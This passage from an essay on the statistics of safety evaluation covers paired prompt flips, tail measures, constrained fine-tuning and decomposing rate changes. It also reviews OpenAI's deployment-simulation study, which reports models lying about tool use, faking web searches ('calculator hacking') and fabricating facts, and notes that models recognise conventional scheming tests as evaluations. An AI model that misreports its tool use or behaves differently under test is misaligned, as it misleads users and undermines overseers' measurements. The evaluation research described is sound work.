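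$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;\text{share made worse}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)$$

In Example A, both rates are 4.11%, so the share of prompts that failed only in the second run could be anything from zero (if the same 411 prompts failed both times) to 4.11% (if every failure in the second run was new).

Rank invariance, the assumption that an intervention leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, is hard to believe for most safety interventions. Training a model to refuse cyberattack requests should move those requests down the ranking, below others that the training didn't affect. Evaluators who run both models on the same prompts can check the assumption, but they no longer need it because they can compare each prompt's results directly.

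### Counting flips

When each model has one yes-or-no outcome per prompt, the whole comparison fits in a four-cell table. Example A doesn't include the number of prompts that failed in both runs. If that number were 300, the table would look like this:

| | Acceptable after | Harmful after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable before | 9,478 | 111 | 9,589 |
| Harmful before | 111 | 300 | 411 |
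| Total | 9,589 | 411 | 10,000 |

The 111 prompts at the top right are *negative flips*, which the model handled acceptably before the intervention and unacceptably after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items, which is 1.11% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 1.16%.

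The two definitions nearly agree when the old model passes most of the test, as it usually does in safety work. They differ widely when the old model fails most of it. In one update that Sheng and Lu studied, a new version of Mistral failed 248 of the 449 math problems that the old version had solved. That is 55% by their definition, but about 5% of the 5,000 problems in the test.

Quinn McNemar published the standard significance test for such tables in 1947. It uses only the prompts that flipped. If the intervention didn't change the overall failure rate, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, so with b negative flips and c positive ones the statistic

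$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 flips, an exact calculation, the same as for coin tosses, is safer. Prompts with the same outcome in both runs add no noise, which is why pairing makes the comparison more precise. In this table the change in the failure rate has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. It would be 0.28 if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts.

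McNemar's test still tests only whether the average changed, though. Here b and c are both 111, so the statistic is zero even though 222 prompts changed. Evaluators have to apply the test within categories to detect changes that cancel out overall. In the self-harm category, 20 new failures and no fixes give a p-value of about two in a million.

### Flips that are only noise

If a prompt fails 10% of the time under both models and an evaluator samples it once per model, it has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of appearing to get worse, by passing under the first model and failing under the second. It has the same chance of appearing to get better. In general, a prompt with the same failure probability p under both models appears to get worse with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half.

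This noise can hide a serious change. In Example B, the intervention removed most of the occasional failures but left ten prompts out of 1,000 failing 90% of the time. With one response per prompt, comparing two runs of the old model would produce 9.7 negative flips on average, while comparing the old model with the new one would produce 9.0 if the prompts kept their ranks. The negative flip rate would therefore make the intervention look slightly better than no intervention.

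Greedy decoding removes most of this randomness, but it can miss large changes in probability, and a tiny shift between two equally likely answers can flip the result. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured both errors by testing Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions. He ran each question ten times per model with random sampling and compared the results with single greedy answers. Greedy decoding showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over ten draws. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

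Cacioli's definition of "reliably" comes from clinical psychology, where the *Reliable Change Index* divides the change in a patient's score by the standard error of the difference and treats anything beyond 1.96 as real. Cacioli used one standard error for every question. The Llama models always got many questions right or always got them wrong, which made it so small that a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. This threshold is too lenient, because a question with an unchanged 50% chance of a right answer would shift by two or more answers about half the time, and one with an unchanged 10% chance about a quarter of the time. The 25% and 42% are therefore rough. The paper's totals for the Llama models also conflict, with 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another.

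The results for Alibaba's Qwen models are more convincing because the changes were large. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points overall between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, improving on 306 of the 2,000 questions and falling on 254. On at least half of those 560 questions, the score changed by at least nine answers out of ten, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Running a model against itself

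The most direct way to measure the noise is to draw two independent sets of responses from the old model and compare them as one would compare the old model with the new. The flips between the two sets are a baseline, and only flips beyond it are evidence of an effect. The new model also needs a second run, because its noise depends on its own failure probabilities.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), a study of automatically revised instructions, includes a small check of this kind. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same 42 test items twice with unchanged instructions, one outcome changed, even though the model ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. Ten outcomes changed after another model edited the instructions. The comparison is loose because it rests on one rerun and the edited instructions were based on a different original from the one used in the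 rerun.

With K draws per prompt from each model, evaluators can also subtract the noise with a formula. Writing p̂₀ and p̂₁ for a prompt's observed failure rates, they average this quantity over all prompts:

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)^2-\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)+\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{K-1}$$

The result estimates the average squared change in the true failure probabilities. It averages zero if none of them changed, and its square root would be about 0.5 in the opening example. It needs at least two draws per prompt and can't identify which prompts' probabilities changed. Using it to evaluate safety interventions is a proposal.

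Neither method covers differences between training runs. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no deliberate change. A developer who retrains a model from scratch will see flips like these whatever the purpose of the new training.

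### Flips in real updates

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six tests of knowledge, math and coding, using one greedy answer from each version. The table gives six of their 30 results, including the lowest and highest flip rates.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Previously correct | Negative flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
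| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School math | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School math | +35.6 | 657 | 32 | 4.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | General exam questions | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | General exam questions | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Graduate science | +7.6 | 127 | 60 | 47.2% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder math | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

Even updates that raised accuracy a great deal made some previously correct answers wrong. But not all of these new errors reflect a lost ability. On the graduate science test, the models scored little better than they would have by guessing among the four options, and a model that guesses correctly once has a three in four chance of guessing wrong the next time.

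Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which answers would flip. The new model's confidence predicted this best on multiple-choice questions and simpler math, while measures of how far the two versions' probabilities had diverged helped more often on harder math and code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three reported cases clearly improved, by 1.8 percentage points. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results.

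Revising a model's instructions can change individual outcomes just as much. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the instructions for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. On a 49-question test of whether courtroom statements count as hearsay, eight of GPT-4o-mini's answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, for a net loss of one. In five of the nine combinations of test and model, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change.

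Only two of the nine net changes are statistically significant at the 5% level under the exact McNemar's test, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. The new instructions fixed 12 cases and broke two on a test of following instructions. They also fixed ten of 38 cases and broke none on a test closer to safety, which required the model to remove private details from a request before passing it on.

Most of these tests measure accuracy, so they don't show how often safety behavior flips. Ma and colleagues (2024), whom Mitra and Mahmud cite, studied toxic text detection, which is closer to safety behavior, in models that developers access over the internet. Across updates to those models, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

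### The worst changes

A flip count weights every new failure equally and ignores prompts that were already failing and got worse. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extends negative flips to graded scores. It subtracts each item's old score from its new one, then reports the share of items that got worse and the average size of the deterioration. That average still mixes many trivial changes with a few severe ones.

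A tail average of the changes focuses on the most severe ones. The evaluator subtracts each prompt's old outcome from its new one and averages the worst 5% of the differences, or another share chosen in advance. In the opening example, the worst half of the changes averages +0.5, while the ordinary tail average doesn't change.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost et al., 2026) uses this measure to choose between computer programs. Claude Opus 5 wrote rules for admitting requests to a batch on a graphics processor, with first-come, first-served as the baseline. Rules chosen for their average difference from the baseline were 29.8% better on average, but did worse than the baseline on 7.5% of request streams. Rules chosen for the worst 5% of differences were only 12.3% better on average, but did worse on fewer than 0.01% of streams. Choosing by the 95th percentile of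 the differences gave the same average gain, with slightly worse results in the worst cases.

They also rely on a useful inequality. If T is the average over the worst stated share, and Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes without and with the intervention, then

$$T(Y_1)-T(Y_0)\;\le\;T(Y_1-Y_0)$$

The tail average of harm can't rise by more than the tail average of the changes. If the worst 5% of changes are improvements on average, both the overall mean and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes must have fallen. Safety evaluators can rarely use this guarantee, because a prompt that never failed before the intervention can't improve. If more than 5% of prompts never failed, the worst 5% of changes can't be improvements on average. The tail average of the changes is still a good description of how the worst-affected prompts fared.

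Noise badly inflates the average of the worst observed changes, because those changes are partly due to unlucky draws. If every prompt fails 10% of the time under both models and the evaluator draws ten responses from each, the worst 1% of changes in failure rate will average about +0.36, even though no prompt's true failure rate changed. The evaluator should estimate the average from fresh responses, as with any prompts selected for their bad results.

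### Limiting how many prompts get much worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, build a limit on paired changes into training itself. Their method is for developers who want to fine-tune a model on a new task without losing its safe behavior. It uses a set of prompts, each with a safe response, and measures how much less likely that response has become:

$$\Delta_i=\log \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{safe response}_i)-\log \pi_{\text{new}}(\text{safe response}_i)$$

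Here π is the probability that a model gives to the response, and a positive Δ means that safety on that prompt has degraded. A common approach is to keep the average degradation below some limit μ. Their Proposition 2.1 shows why this may not be enough. For any threshold τ above μ, and any share α with ατ < μ, a set of non-negative degradations can average no more than μ while a share α of them exceeds τ. The proof constructs such a set by having a share α of prompts degrade by slightly more than τ and the rest not at all, which makes the average only slightly more than ατ. With μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, for example, 9% of prompts could degrade by 1.1 each and the average would be 0.099.

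If no prompt improves, as the proposition assumes, the average does limit the damage. By Markov's inequality, at most μ/τ of the prompts, or 10% in the example, can degrade by more than τ. But in practice some prompts improve, and a limit on the average then allows any amount of damage that those improvements offset. For example, if half the prompts degrade by 2 and half improve by 2, the average is zero. This seems a stronger argument against averaging than the proposition itself.

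Entesari and Fazlyab instead require that no more than a share α of the safety examples degrade by more than τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

This cap on the exceedance rate of the paired changes is called a *chance constraint*. Training can't use it directly because each prompt's count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which provides no gradient. The method replaces the jump with a ramp that is never below it, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), so satisfying the ramp version guarantees the original. Each training step makes the ordinary update for the new task unless that would move the model too quickly toward breaking the constraint. In that case, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee is only approximate because the method estimates the constraint from small batches of examples.

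The main experiments set τ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 10. With those values the ramp simplifies to 10Δ when Δ is positive and zero otherwise, so the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\Delta_i,\,0)\le 0.005$$

That is a limit on an average in which improvements count as zero, so gains can't offset losses. It implies that no more than 5% of examples degrade by more than 0.1. But because the experiments tested this very strict average, they are weak evidence that capping the share of examples that degrade works better than capping a mean.

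Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on safe responses, then fine-tuned them on one of three tasks with 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful requests with harmful answers. They measured harm on 700 other requests, counting a response as harmful if a classifier gave it a harm probability above 0.4. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, on two of the tasks.

| | Harmful, sentiment task | Task accuracy | Harmful, math task | Task accuracy |
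|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| With the constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. It barely reduced what the model learned on sentiment, but it prevented most of the learning on math. Staying as safe as before is also a modest goal for some of these models, since Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 79% of the requests before fine-tuning.

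Entesari and Fazlyab also report quantiles of the harm probability but don't subtract them, which would give quantile treatment effects. On the sentiment task, adding the constraint to fine-tuning lowered the median by 0.17 and the 90th percentile by 0.16, but the 99th by only 0.045, from 0.992 to 0.947. For the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of harmful responses stayed within one percentage point of its starting value of 54.6% on all three tasks, while the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. Those rises are about the size of the variation between training runs, so they may be noise rather than a real worsening of the upper tail.

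The paper doesn't report the share of prompts that degraded by more than τ, which the constraint is supposed to limit. It also doesn't test the same training method with an ordinary cap on the mean, which would be the natural comparison. The constraint applies to the probability of prewritten safe responses, but the harm scores come from responses the model writes. A model could assign high probability to the prewritten refusals and still give a harmful answer to a request that isn't in the safety data.

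## Tracing a change to categories of prompt and to the mix of users

Comparing two models prompt by prompt requires both to answer the same prompts. But developers also track failure rates in real use, where requests change from week to week, and they revise their tests when old prompts become too easy. A score can then change because the model behaves differently or because the prompts differ. Demographers had the same problem when they compared death rates in two populations with different mixes of ages, and in the 1950s they found a simple way to separate the two causes. The proposal here is to apply their method to safety scores.

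### Splitting a change in the average

Example C is an invented chatbot that receives two kinds of prompt.

| | Share before | Share after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 90% | 95% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Risky prompts | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All prompts | 100% | 100% | 1.9% | 1.925% |

The model now fails 50% more often on the prompts that make up nearly all of its traffic. The average failure rate rose by only 0.025 percentage points because the share of risky prompts halved at the same time.

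In Example A the category shares were fixed, so only the failure rates could move the average. When the shares change too, the formula needs a second term. Writing w for a category's share, r for its failure rate, and 0 and 1 for before and after,

$$\text{change in average}=\underbrace{\sum_c w_c^0\,(r_c^1-r_c^0)}_{\text{rate effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_c (w_c^1-w_c^0)\,r_c^1}_{\text{composition effect}}$$

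The *rate effect* comes from the model behaving differently on the same kinds of prompt. In Example C, it is 0.90 × 0.5 = +0.45 points. The *composition effect* comes from a change in the mix of prompts. In the same example, it is 0.05 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.425 points.

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published versions based on regression, which economists have since used to study wage gaps. Some recent papers call all of these methods the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, object to the combined name because the two methods coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no and the explanatory variables are categories. Failure rates by type of prompt meet both conditions. Kitagawa's version needs only shares and rates, so an outside researcher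 could apply it to a developer's published table without seeing the conversations.

Both effects are estimates and need confidence intervals. With 10,000 prompts from each period, the rate effect in Example C would have a standard error of about 0.22 points, so an effect of +0.45 points would be barely significant. Because there are so few risky prompts, they contribute more than half of the variance, even though their failure rate didn't change.

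### Which mix to hold fixed

The formula above measures the rate effect with the old mix of prompts. Using the new mix is equally valid, and gives a rate effect of 0.95 × 0.5 = +0.475 points and a composition effect of 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.45. Each effect differs by 0.025 points between the two methods because ordinary prompts became both more common and more likely to fail. The product of those two changes is counted in the composition effect when using the old mix and in the rate effect when using the new one. Kitagawa's main version averages the two methods, giving a rate effect of +0.4625 and a composition effect of −0.4375. Her other version reports the product separately as an interaction, giving +0.45 for rate, −0.45 for composition and +0.025 for the interaction.

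These differences are small, but the choice of mix can reverse the conclusion when failure rates in different categories move in opposite directions. Suppose the failure rate on risky prompts had also fallen, from 10% to 5%. With the old mix, the rate effect would be 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 points, a slight improvement. With the new mix, it would be 0.475 − 0.25 = +0.225 points, a clear deterioration.

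The old mix suits judging what an intervention did to existing traffic, and the new mix suits deciding whether to keep the intervention. An evaluator should choose one in advance, report the other alongside it, and publish the shares and rates so that readers can redo the calculation. A single figure is not adequate if the two rate effects have different signs.

The evaluator can also list what each category contributes. A category's contribution to the rate effect is its share times the change in its rate. The composition terms need an adjustment because the raw term for ordinary prompts is positive in Example C, even though a larger share of ordinary prompts lowers the average. Subtracting the overall average from each category's rate fixes this without changing the total. With the old rates and the old average of 1.9%, ordinary prompts contribute 0.05 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.045 points and risky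 prompts contribute −0.05 × (10 − 1.9) = −0.405 points.

It helps to total the gains and losses across categories separately. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, a study of methods for removing *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. One repair almost eliminated the backdoor on a test with 100 image classes and raised overall accuracy on normal images by 0.72 points. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points, though choosing the worst of 100 classes exaggerates the loss somewhat.

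Regression can handle several characteristics at once, such as topic, language and type of account, but its breakdown of the rate effect depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline category. A plain table of categories avoids this problem. For example, if an intervention raises failure rates on French prompts but not on English ones, language contributes a positive amount to the rate effect when English is the baseline, and a negative amount when French is, because the baseline term then absorbs the increase. The total is the same either way. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2018), in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions*, say that the baseline problem has no simple solution.

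### Extending the method to the tail

Kitagawa's method works unchanged for exceedance rates, because the overall share of outcomes above a fixed threshold is the weighted average of the shares within each category. An evaluator can therefore replace the failure rate with, say, the share of prompts that fail more than half the time. Suppose that share stays at 0.1% for ordinary prompts and 4% for risky ones. The change of mix in Example C would cut the overall share from 0.49% to 0.295%, a drop of about 40%, even though the model is no safer on either kind of prompt.

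A quantile for all prompts generally isn't the weighted average of the quantiles for each category. Suppose prompts in one category, 95% of the total, never fail, and prompts in the other fail half the time. The 99th percentile of the failure probabilities is 0.5 across all prompts. The 99th percentiles of the two categories are 0 and 0.5, and their weighted average is 0.025. Tail averages can't be combined this way either, because the point where the tail begins depends on the mix of categories.

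DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) dealt with this by *reweighting*. Their paper, *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, examined where in the American wage distribution factors such as the decline of unions had the greatest effect. In Example C, the evaluator gives each old ordinary prompt a weight of 95/90, or about 1.06, and each old risky prompt a weight of 5/10. The reweighted sample combines the old model's behavior with the new mix of prompts. The difference between the old quantile and the reweighted one is the composition effect, and the difference between the reweighted quantile and the new one is the rate effect.

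With many characteristics, the evaluator fits a model that predicts from a prompt's characteristics x whether it came from the earlier or the later period. An old prompt then gets the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where p(x) is the predicted probability that the prompt came from the later period and p is the share of all prompts that did.

Effects can differ greatly between quantiles. Suppose every ordinary prompt in Example C has a failure probability of 1% before and 1.5% after, and every risky prompt has a failure probability of 10% both before and after. The 92nd percentile is 10% in the old sample, 1% after reweighting and 1.5% in the new sample, so its composition effect is −9 points and its rate effect is +0.5. The 99th percentile is 10% in all three samples, so both of its effects are zero.

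Reweighting splits a change into two parts. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, regard that split as more or less a solved problem, but find it harder to divide each part among individual characteristics. Reweighting for one characteristic at a time gives answers that depend on the order in which the characteristics are taken. Ordinary quantile regression doesn't help, because it describes quantiles among prompts with the same characteristics, and these don't average to the overall quantile.

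Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, proposed replacing each outcome y with a number whose average is the quantile. They call it the *recentered influence function* (RIF):

$$\mathrm{RIF}(y)=q+\frac{\tau-\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}}{f(q)}$$

Here q is the quantile at share τ, and 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 for outcomes up to q and 0 otherwise. The density f(q) measures how closely outcomes are packed around q.

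Suppose the 99th percentile of the failure probabilities is 0.40 and the density there is 0.1, so about 0.1% of prompts lie in each interval of width 0.01 near it. The RIF is 0.30 for every prompt at or below the 99th percentile and 10.30 for every prompt above it, and its average is 0.40. If 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 5.5% of risky prompts lie above 0.40, the average RIF is 0.35 for ordinary prompts and 0.85 for risky ones. Moving 5% of the traffic from risky to ordinary prompts lowers the 99th percentile by roughly 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. In effect, the method divides the change in the share of prompts above 0.40 by the density.

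The 2018 paper combines reweighting with the RIF in five steps:

1. Find the quantile and estimate the density there in the old sample, the reweighted old sample and the new sample.
2. Compute the RIF of every outcome, and regress it on the prompts' characteristics in each sample.
3. Multiply the old sample's coefficients by the change in the average characteristics. This gives each characteristic's part of the composition effect.
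4. Subtract the reweighted sample's coefficients from the new sample's and multiply by the new average characteristics. This gives each one's part of the rate effect.
5. Compare the total from step 3 with the composition effect from reweighting alone. The gap is the approximation error, which Firpo and colleagues say researchers should always report.

An evaluator doesn't have to program this from scratch. According to RDocumentation, the R package ddecompose performs the regression, reweighting and RIF decompositions.

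The least reliable part of this method is the estimate of the outcomes' density. A test of 1,000 prompts has ten outcomes above the 99th percentile, so the density estimate there depends on a handful of prompts. If that estimate is half the true density, every estimated effect doubles. The problem is worse when outcomes bunch at a few values. With ten draws per prompt, every observed failure rate is a multiple of 0.1, so the density is zero between those values and infinite at them. Software will still produce a number by smoothing over the gaps, but the number depends on how much it smooths.

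Firpo and colleagues had to deal with bunching even with about a quarter of a million men in each period. The survey they used capped the highest earnings, and the share of men at the cap rose from 0.7% in 1988–90 to 3.6% in 2014–16. A standard correction gave many of these men the same wage, creating a visible spike in the density. Firpo and colleagues replaced that wage with random draws from a curve estimated from tax data. Safety evaluators have no comparable outside record of the worst outcomes. They should decompose exceedance rates for severity ratings and small tests, and use the RIF only for large samples with finely graded outcomes.

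### What a decomposition leaves open about causes

A rate effect shows that prompts with the same label fail more often than before, which can happen even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model is the same, but half of the risky prompts in Example C came from people who learned to word them innocently. The evaluator's classifier now labels these prompts ordinary, but the model still fails on 10% of them. For every 90 truly ordinary prompts, which fail 1% of the time, there would be 5 disguised ones, so the failure rate in the ordinary category would be 1.47%, close to the 1.5% in the example.

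Reweighting relies on the same assumption, which economists call *ignorability*. Among prompts with the same recorded characteristics, unrecorded characteristics must have the same distribution before and after. Reweighting also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of prompt in the new traffic must have appeared in the old. If a developer adds image uploads together with a new model, reweighting can't estimate how the old model would have handled the images.

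The intervention may itself cause the composition effect. A model that refuses more firmly may drive away people who want help with fraud, and a developer who treated the change in users as unrelated to the intervention would miss that benefit. Fortin and colleagues describe a similar problem in studies of unions. The economist H. Gregg Lewis pointed out that abolishing unions would change the wages of non-union workers too, so their current wages don't show what everyone would earn without unions. Fortin and colleagues conclude that decompositions measure contributions in an accounting sense and suggest which explanations to investigate, but generally don't establish causes.

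A developer can get better evidence by randomly assigning users to the old and new models during the same weeks. An easier option is to run both models on both sets of prompts. In the example with disguised prompts, the old model would fail on those prompts as often as the new one, so the apparent rate effect would disappear.

### When category averages miss the change

Even a correct rate effect can hide changes within categories, because it uses only their averages. In *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2014) tested how much this matters by reexamining the Jobs First welfare experiment. The program had raised earnings in the middle of the distribution and lowered them near the top. They asked whether different average effects on different groups of women could have produced that pattern.

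They divided the women into groups, for example by education, and calculated the program's average effect on each group. They added that effect to the earnings of every woman in the group who had stayed on the old program. The result is the earnings distribution that Jobs First would have produced if it had affected everyone within each group equally. They then compared the quantile effects implied by this distribution with the real ones.

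The simulated effects were nearly flat when the groups were based on education, with almost no losses near the top. Letting each group's effect vary by quarter, which gave 21 separate averages, hardly helped. Both versions also wrongly left no one without earnings, because they added an amount to every zero. In the real data, women had no earnings in 55% of quarters under the old program and 48% under Jobs First.

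A third version matched the share of women without earnings and applied the average effects only to women with earnings. It reproduced the general shape of the gains in the middle of the distribution but understated their size, and it didn't fully capture the losses at the top. After a correction for multiple testing, formal tests rejected this version for every grouping by a single characteristic, including education, marital status and past earnings. When two characteristics were combined, the tests rejected it in six of 15 cases at the 5% level. The other nine cases are weak evidence that finer groups solve the problem, because some combinations split the data into more than 60 cells, which made the correction very strict.

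The average effects didn't differ significantly by education, but they varied with what the women had earned seven quarters before the experiment: +$157 a quarter for those with no earnings, +$35 for low earners and −$361 for high earners.

The same mistake is easy to make with safety scores. In Example B, the average failure probability didn't change, so a table that put all 1,000 prompts in one category would show no change. Adding zero to each prompt's failure probability gives a flat quantile curve, but the real curve rises by 0.70 at the top. Evaluators can run this check on any set of categories, although the many prompts that never fail will cause the same trouble as women with no earnings. The earnings result suggests grouping prompts by topic and also by how often the old model failed on them in a separate set of draws.

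### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to measure a new model's behavior on the old mix of prompts before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. They then had the new model write the next response to what remained, which they call the *prefix*. An automated grader checked these responses for misbehavior, and the researchers used the rate it found as their forecast for the new model in real use. After release, they applied the same grader to actual traffic.

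The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the study left out business accounts and conversations with attachments. The grader tracked 20 categories, of which eleven covered harmful content, such as hate and unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine covered dishonesty and similar problems, such as inventing the results of a web search. The labels were yes or no, so the study can't show changes in severity.

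OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and nine of the harmful-content categories have such a test. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real failure rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The main result is that the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), while the usual tests predicted it in seven (54%).

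Extremism accounts for part of the gap. The usual test for it found no failures in any model, so it couldn't predict the direction of change, and the paper counts all three releases as misses. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the usual tests score seven. If smaller changes are included, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. Finding no failures is a real weakness in the extremism test, but the simulation's advantage on the other eight categories was modest.

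### How accurate the forecasts were

Predicting the rate itself is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results and compared them with a simple baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the error measure they had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). The table shows six categories, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

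| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was very accurate, so a developer who had run it would have known about the increase before release. The largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled to 21 times the forecast, so assuming no change would have been much closer.

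Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors the simulation, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong about categories chosen for having changed a lot. It also gives a developer little guidance before release, when nobody knows which rates will change. The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across three releases, but much of that is probably because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others.

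The researchers disclosed that they had revised their forecasts. They registered the first set in March, before GPT-5.4 was released, and a second set in April, after making the simulation more realistic but before seeing the outcomes. They then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Another error had weakened the forecasts based on the usual tests. Correcting both errors made the simulation compare less favorably with each of these alternatives.

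OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to trust any single alarming forecast. It also says the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

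### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different prompts (a composition effect) or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the source of the prompts are the same in that run as in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so any difference between the two must come from the simulated environment. The difference between GPT-5.4's results on the old and new prefixes measures the effect of the changed prompts.

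The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web searches and other tools are a more lasting problem, because their results change over time.

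The small effect of changed prompts supports testing a new model on old traffic, but it was measured across successive models in one product line. A model with new abilities could attract different requests. The simulation also generates only one response per conversation, so it can't capture how users change their behavior over several exchanges with the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

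Failure rates also varied a good deal while the model stayed the same. For the median category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments. A developer who compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one could easily mistake it for an effect of the new model.

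Another advantage of real prefixes is that models have difficulty recognizing them as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. For the conventional tests in the comparison, including ones for scheming and coding, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The method is hardest to apply to agents, which may edit files or send messages hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents used by OpenAI's staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy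 of the code and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

Outside evaluators don't have access to ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these older conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

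## Measuring failures too rare for the test set

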